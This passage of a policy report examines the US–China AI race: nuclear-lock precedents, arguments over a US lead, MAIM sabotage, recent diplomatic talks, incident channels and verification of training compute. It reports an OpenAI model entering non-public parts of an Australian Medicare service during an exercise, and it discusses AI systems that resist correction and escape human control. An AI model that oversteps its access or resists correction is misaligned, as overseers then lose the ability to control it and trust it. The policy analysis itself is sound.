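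None of these studies can easily separate cause from effect. Two governments that expect to fight will both buy weapons, and if war follows, the weapons may not have caused it. The statistics fit the view that arms races make war somewhat more likely, but they don't support a precise figure. The studies also measure military spending, which includes little of what countries spend on AI.

### When rivals made each other safer

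In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using the weapon without a code. It wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would also have been a disaster for Americans. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear it.

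Jeffrey Ding studied such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that how easily countries can share safety technology depends largely on how complicated it is. A simple idea can spread through a speech, but a more advanced lock is part of the weapon's design, so engineers from both countries have to work together to transfer it and may reveal how their weapons work.

Later cases show these limits. In the 1990s American and Russian laboratories worked together to protect Russia's nuclear material, with a lot of American money. When China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the same decade, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal but didn't share its locks, and Pakistani officials worried that American devices might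 contain a hidden off switch.

Political relations matter as well as technology. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016. Competition between the two countries has since derailed official contact on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. Experts without a government mandate still meet, most recently in July 2026.

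A safety device also helps only if people use it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed that commanders had set the launch codes for one type of missile to all zeros so that the codes wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, as with the nuclear locks, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. This is a good argument for sharing methods that only prevent accidents, but a weaker one for sharing methods that also make a model more useful. The locks didn't make Soviet warheads more powerful, but a method that made AI agents more reliable would also make them more valuable to a Chinese company or general.

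### How AI differs from earlier arms races

It is debatable whether today's rivalry counts as an arms race at all, but the comparison would have limits even if it did.

**Private companies develop most AI.** Governments ordered the battleships and missiles and could cancel them. Neither Washington nor Beijing can stop AI development by changing its own military orders, so a treaty would have to bind companies too. As in the missile race, though, the people with the best information also have something to gain. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, as warnings about Soviet missiles came from the Air Force.

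**AI has civilian uses.** A country that limits its AI development gives up civilian benefits as well as military power, whereas one that scrapped an ICBM gave up only military power. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell what a data centre is for. Civilian uses also complicate attempts to copy nuclear deterrence, because a threat to destroy a rival's data centres is a threat to its economy.

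**AI is easier to copy.** Soviet spies obtained details of the American bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build its own because it also had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals or downloads a model's parameters can use them as soon as they have enough chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build even superintelligence on widely available hardware. A cautious leader in AI therefore has less time before others catch up. Copying can also help safety, since a developer can adopt a published safety method much faster than a navy could rebuild its ships.

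**The technology itself may be a hazard.** Nuclear weapons can go off by accident, but AI might also pursue goals of its own. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. If people lose control of the AI, the winner gains nothing by finishing first. That would give both governments a stronger reason to cooperate than the Cold War rivals had, since a country that built a working bomb could expect to control it. It would also be harder to learn from mistakes than it was for NASA after the Apollo fire, because a system that resists correction might not allow a second attempt. The likelihood of losing control is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that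 AI systems seeking power pose a large risk to humanity's survival or that they pose none.

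## Would a longer lead for one country make AI safer?

A longer lead would make AI safer only if the leading country used the extra time for safety, and if no rival stole its models or attacked its data centres first. The American lead of about four to eight months is too short for most of what defenders of that lead want to use it for, and no single company controls it.

### The case for a lead

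Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a longer lead in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his series Situational Awareness. He expects AI systems to eventually take over AI research and improve very quickly, which is known as an intelligence explosion. Developers might then need to stop for six months to make sure they could still control their systems, or move much of their computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead can "cash in" parts of its lead this way, as Aschenbrenner puts it, but a country only two months ahead probably won't risk it, because its rival might reach superintelligence first. The basic model of a race supports him here, because its leader takes more care as the lead grows.

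Aschenbrenner also argues that democracies must hold the lead. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If superintelligence did decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. A dictator with that lead could dominate other countries and use obedient robot police to make a coup or uprising at home impossible. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because each side would gain too much by breaking it. He would rather have the United States use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear technology.

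In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei puts more weight on chips. If China obtains millions of advanced chips, he expects a "bipolar world" in which both the United States and China have extremely powerful AI. In a passage quoted in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he warns that China could then pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If export controls work, he expects the United States and its allies to lead at least temporarily. According to another passage in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, they might turn that lead into a lasting advantage because AI can help build better AI.

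The argument about time conflicts with the argument about democracy, because the more a government fears a rival's victory, the less of its lead it will give up for safety. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a chance of losing control above 10% if the alternative was to fall behind. By comparison, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere to be no more than three in a million.

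### Is the American lead long enough?

Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up most or all of a lead of four to eight months. By his standard, a two-year lead leaves room for safety but a two-month lead does not, and the United States' lead is much closer to two months.

An American pause might shorten the lead by less than the length of the pause, though, because Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models would have nothing new to copy. If the pause halved the speed of Chinese progress, stopping for six months would shorten the lead by only three.

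Theft could wipe out a lead in a day. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their most important methods, or even the parameters of a finished model. He wants the laboratories to lock themselves down. Hendrycks and colleagues think the laboratories can keep out terrorists but not the most capable governments. Trying to keep those governments out could take years, and it would force out many of the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies.

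China has about a seventh of America's computing power, though, so it could run far fewer copies of a stolen model and would take longer to build the next one. Chip controls would therefore preserve part of the lead even after a theft, which is a good reason to rely on them, as Amodei does.

Competition among American companies is a more immediate problem. One company might be six months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only one month ahead of another American company. If it paused alone for six months, its American competitor would overtake it after one, so the pause would delay the dangerous stage by a month at most. The United States could use the whole six months only if the government stopped every leading company at once or the companies agreed to stop together.

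Even a well-timed national pause might not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list several catastrophic risks, including misuse, war and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, and point out that some could arise long after the first AGI. A six-month pause would help only with problems that researchers can solve in that time.

But some safety research may be possible only on very capable systems, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede to supporters of racing. If so, a lead is most useful late in development, when the leader can study a dangerous system before anyone else has one.

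### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs behind such a project are also reasons not to start it. They accept two assumptions for the sake of argument:

- **Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.** This requires a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one. It also requires a way to overcome nuclear deterrence.
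- **Governments understand this and put their own survival first.**

On these assumptions, a racing country faces three dangers. A rival may attack the project before it is finished, because its completion would leave the rival defenceless. If nobody attacks, the country may lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to work out how to control the system, though they don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. If the country keeps control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower its courts, legislature and voters.

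Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If China can spy on the American project, it can copy the results and keep up. If it can't, it has more reason to attack. China might hold back if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead that gives the United States enough time for safety work would also frighten a rival.

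Supporters of racing often assume the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman consider it a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to race only if the other does. The table shows a country's payoffs in each case, using Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only this country holds back |
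|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back in the trust dilemma is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is above about 11%, so a country would need only a little trust in its rival. But these payoffs are illustrative, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%.

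Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would change that decision. So would a chance of more than about 11% that racing leads to an equally disastrous war, because the total risk of racing would then exceed 20%.

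Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions, but many supporters of an American lead don't. A government may want better weapons, faster growth and more exports without expecting any one system to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

A longer lead could also weaken the case for restraint. A country so far ahead that it expects to finish the race before anyone can react may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. It would then face a prisoner's dilemma instead of a trust dilemma, because it would want to race even if it trusted its rivals to hold back.

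### The triple risk

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that a race risks defeat, war and loss of control. A lead reduces the risk of defeat, but they doubt it does much about the other two. They object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on three things. China would have to let the United States finish. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable harm. And the American government would have to want to use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

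The evidence so far is against Aschenbrenner on whether the leading country would use its lead to work on safety. Trump has treated guardrails as a threat to the American lead, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 mostly came after accidents.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race could lead to war. Armed forces might hand more decisions to AI, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Each side might also overestimate its strength, for example because it didn't know hackers had already got into its weapons. Taiwan's chip factories could make the island an even more dangerous source of conflict.

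They are less sure that a country would start a war just to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a lead is less threatening to rivals and less valuable to the country that holds it.

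Still, Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival could see that the leader's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. That is when Aschenbrenner wants the leader to slow down. A six-month pause then would give the rival six months to decide whether to attack, perhaps without knowing that the leader had paused.

The rival could have good reasons to worry. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that a country with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its rivals' projects. The leader could also lose control of its system, which would endanger the rival even if the leader had no hostile plans.

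### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. They describe a ladder of possible responses:

1. Spies read a laboratory's messages and find out what it is building.
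2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a leader couldn't protect itself by moving its data centres underground. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and would still be open to hackers and disloyal employees. If every country knows that rivals would disable a bid for dominance, none should attempt one. They believe this could delay superintelligence without a treaty. To keep the threats from turning into a war, they recommend that governments make clear how they would respond, build large data centres far from cities and prefer cyberattacks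 to bombs.

MAIM has a weakness that nuclear deterrence mostly avoids, because no event as clear as a missile launch separates ordinary AI research from a bid for dominance. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but acting early risks attacking a data centre that was only training an AI model for office work.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a determined project, or that a country would bomb a nuclear power's data centres over activity that looks harmless. They cite a 2025 article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, which argued that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. But American companies openly aim for superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues still discuss sabotage as a hypothetical. Either the threat isn't deterring anyone or China doesn't yet see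 these projects as bids for dominance.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that MAIM would require laboratories to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both under mutual sabotage and under an American government project to win the race. They consider loss of control less likely under mutual sabotage, because threats of sabotage would slow development. These ratings are their own judgements, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt.

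Sabotage could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If hackers corrupted a model's training without the developer noticing, the developer might release a system that behaved unpredictably. Open attacks on a power supply would be less likely to cause such an accident, but more likely to provoke retaliation.

### What would a leader have to do?

To use a lead to make AI safer, the American government would have to decide in advance which test results would trigger a slowdown, because officials will find excuses not to slow down more easily once a rival is close. It would have to apply the rule to every leading American developer and protect their models from theft during the slowdown. The companies would also need to move computing power into safety research, since a slowdown without progress on safety would only postpone the danger.

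The leader would then have to convince its rival that the pause was real, and satellite photographs of its data centres wouldn't be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that report their location and can't be used for training without permission. They also suggest AI inspectors that would examine a data centre's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, though they admit that these inspectors are still speculative.

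Any inspection has to reveal enough to reassure the rival without exposing military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian work and no army or business would depend on it yet. That is optimistic, because companies may use the same data centres to serve customers and train their next models, so a superintelligence project might look like ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman concede that checks would be harder if developers could train such a system in smaller data centres or spread the work across many sites.

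The leading country would also have to persuade its rival that it wouldn't use its advantage for conquest. Amodei has proposed that democracies share the benefits of AI with countries that support their strategy to promote democracy, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, but he has also called for "robust military superiority". Chinese leaders could reasonably see the offer as a demand to give up their political system.

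### What if China were ahead?

The argument about time applies to any leader. If China were two years ahead, it could also stop for six months and still be ahead. Beijing might find a pause easier to impose, since it already makes its companies withdraw products that break its rules.

But a Chinese lead would disappear quickly if Chinese companies kept publishing their best models, so China would have to keep those models closed to gain any time for safety work. It would also have to address more dangers than it does now, since its binding rules deal mostly with content and its companies' models have weak safeguards against hacking.

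Democracy is one reason to prefer an American lead, because China has no free elections or independent courts that could stop its leaders from using superintelligence against their own people. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China, but they doubt that American democracy would survive if a handful of officials or executives controlled an AI stronger than any army. An American lead is therefore safer in this respect only if Congress, the courts and voters can still restrain whoever controls the AI.

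The United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese promise to use a lead responsibly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. If a Chinese laboratory were two years ahead and announced a six-month pause for safety, American officials would probably want inspectors in its data centres before they believed it. Chinese officials would have just as much reason to want inspectors in American data centres.

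## What can the two governments agree on while they compete?

The American and Chinese governments can probably agree to compare safety tests and warn each other about serious accidents, because neither step would slow their developers much. They promised a warning channel in September 2026, but by early December they had published no rules for it. Both oppose slowing AI development, and an agreement to slow it would take far more trust and much better inspections.

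### What they have agreed so far

| Date | Event | Result | Written or spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First government talks on AI, in Geneva | An exchange of views about risks | Separate accounts, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | President Joe Biden and Xi meet in Lima | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in the White House summary |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Written, in separate statements |
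| 10 November 2026 | Bessent speaks in New York | An American plan to exchange testing practices | Prepared speech by one side |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | People should be involved in major military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent on television |

In Geneva, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. Six months later, it was easier for the two presidents to promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, since neither had any reason to leave that decision to software.

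In its fact sheet announcing the September agreement, the White House promised another exchange by November but didn't define "incident", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Washington calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

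In his November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times. China's public summary listed neither subject, so Beijing may not have accepted this agenda.

The Shenzhen understanding is the least well documented. Bessent described it on CNBC the day after the meeting, but no written statement included it. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems.

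Whether the dialogue has met depends on whether September's trade talks count. Teams led by Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI there, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* counts this as the first session. In October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and its spokeswoman told him to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). UDN then reported that the next session would be on 27 November. Neither government seems to have confirmed publicly that it took place.

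The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Reuters had expected Trump and Xi to meet there for the fourth time this year, but in early December Trump said only that China would be represented in some way, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a broad agreement in Miami is unlikely.

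### Sharing test methods

Comparing test methods requires the least trust, because each side can try the other's method on its own models and see whether it works. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. For example, British testers could explain how they build a simulated company network for a model to attack, without sharing their results.

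Even sharing tests has risks. A developer could train on a good test of hacking ability, so sharing one could make the other side's models more dangerous. Tests also lose their value once developers have seen the questions, which is why CAISI keeps PortBench secret. The two governments could describe their procedures and the failures they look for without sharing the questions.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes more ambitious talks on what developers must do before they release a system. A shared minimum standard would reduce the advantage of skipping tests, but only if both governments enforced it. China already requires security assessments for many public AI services, though mostly to control content, while the White House Accord is voluntary.

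### Warning each other about incidents

An incident channel is meant to stop an accident from looking like an attack. It could work like this:

1. A developer discovers that its AI system has done something dangerous outside the company and tells its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to report to the other country.
3. They send a warning with technical details, such as the network addresses involved and whether the system is still running.
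4. The other government compares the details with what it sees on its own networks and asks questions.
5. Both sides exchange updates until the developer has stopped the system and repaired the damage.

OpenAI has already had an accident that crossed a border. It said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether the United States was attacking them.

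The channel wasn't operating in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that contact still relied mostly on senior officials speaking directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That may be enough for an event that unfolds over a week, but AI agents can break into many computers overnight, before officials can speak.

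The governments haven't said publicly what would trigger a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that they need shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, since either side could otherwise mistake a technical failure for an attack. If the threshold is too low, serious warnings will get lost among those about routine failures, and if it is too high, warnings will come after the damage. The governments could start with one clear trigger, such as an AI system breaking into computers in the other country, and add others later.

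They also haven't said who would staff the channel. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks, but the people on duty would need to understand computer logs and be able to reach a decision-maker at night.

We also don't know what either side would have to do after a warning. The sender might have to shut the system down, and the receiver might have to wait a set number of hours before retaliating. Without such duties, the receiver may not believe the warning, because a government could call a deliberate break-in an accident. Proof of an accident would help, but it might reveal how the sender's model works.

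Two problems would remain even with good rules. First, a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and California's AI law gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state. Second, if criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, Beijing may know less about the attack than Washington does.

### Limits on military uses

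Limits on military AI need more trust because outsiders can't see how an army's software makes decisions, and the army can change the software overnight. The Shenzhen understanding is also vague. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first describes human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

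The second promise is much weaker. If a general approves an operation and software then chooses 200 targets without human approval, a human launched the operation but chose none of the targets. Even a rule that a person must approve each target would achieve little if that person had five seconds to read the computer's recommendation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

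Governments will keep some promises of this kind without inspections. A president who gave software control of nuclear weapons would lose power over the most important decision in government, so the 2024 promise is fairly believable. Incentives differ for drones and air defences, where the faster side may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

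A written text with definitions would be a useful next step. In a joint statement with the Netherlands, China endorsed international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations in making them (El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*). The United States opposes global governance of AI, so it is more likely to accept a text with China alone.

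### Proposals to slow down together

Much of the pressure for a slowdown comes from inside the AI industry. In July 2026 employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries.

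Amodei added details on 30 November. He asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous models and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The wait is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results.

Anthropic promised to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to a car near a cliff in thick fog that slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when it ought to stop. Häggström optimistically assumes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach dangerous levels, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. He is right that this is short, though even two weeks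 could be valuable if evaluators found a serious problem and the company extended the wait.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The agreement relies heavily on verification because the countries don't trust each other.

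### How could each side check?

A limit on training needs a unit, and the usual one is the total number of calculations:

training compute = chips × calculations per second × seconds × share of capacity used

An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations per second at the precision developers often use for training. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days at 40% of capacity, they perform about 10^25 calculations.

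The two governments could agree to count advanced AI chips. Few factories can make them, so inspectors could record new chips as they leave the production line and later check that they are where their owners say. Inspectors would have no reliable starting count for older chips, because nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China.

Small errors in counting chips would also matter. If China has two million H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 99% of them, 20,000 are missing. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^25 calculations in about two weeks, but a run of 10^27 would take about four years. A limit on only the largest runs would therefore be much easier to enforce than a low limit.

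**Inspecting data centres.** Satellites and inspectors can find large data centres more easily because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Stanford HAI's global totals imply that AI data centres have about 1.7 kilowatts of power capacity per H100-equivalent chip. A million of these chips would need about 1.7 gigawatts, which is hard to hide, but 20,000 would need only about 35 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary industrial area.

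Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and limit the connections between them. Small groups of chips could then still run models for customers, but the groups couldn't easily be combined to train a large model. Companies would object to letting a rival's inspectors near their equipment, and armies would object more strongly. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so inspectors would need access to other countries too.

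**Checking training runs.** A developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals during training and record the data used in each interval. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and check whether the result matched the saved copy. If the records for 5% of the intervals were false and inspectors checked 50 intervals, they would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.95^50).

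A check that repeats a training run works only for runs that the developer declares. The developer could train a second model on chips that it claims are serving customers. The check also requires the developer's code and data, and differences between chips can change the result slightly even when nobody has cheated.

All three checks would become less effective as training methods improved. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved every year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow a model that once needed eight times the limit. None of the checks could enforce Amodei's waiting period, because inspectors would have to know what a company's researchers were asking its newest model to do.

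### Why Washington and Beijing object

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His adviser Kratsios had warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he would see a slowdown as a risk.

Trump has been less consistent than these statements suggest. After meeting Xi, he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he may have meant national rules. Congress could also change American policy, because the Democrats' victories in the November midterms made safety laws more likely.

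Beijing welcomes talks but not a slowdown. Its foreign ministry responded to the September appeals by saying it saw no reason to pause (Darth Sahara (2026), *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*). Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, argued that Chinese laboratories can't yet perceive the risks that American ones report and should build faster (Stan (2026), *‘Speed up their pace’*). His argument makes sense for a company that wants to catch up, but a laboratory that waits until it sees the danger may have little time to prepare for it.

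The American lead makes it hard to design a slowdown that both sides would accept. Assume that China is six months behind:

- If both countries freeze development today, China stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts.
- If both may advance only to today's American level, China catches up in six months and the United States loses its lead.
- If both halve their speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but China needs 12 months to close it instead of six.

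China would probably reject the first and third, and the United States the second. The United States could offer China more chips for accepting a freeze, but American policy is moving toward giving it fewer. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten export controls, so Chinese officials can easily read his call for restraint as a plan to preserve the American lead. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".
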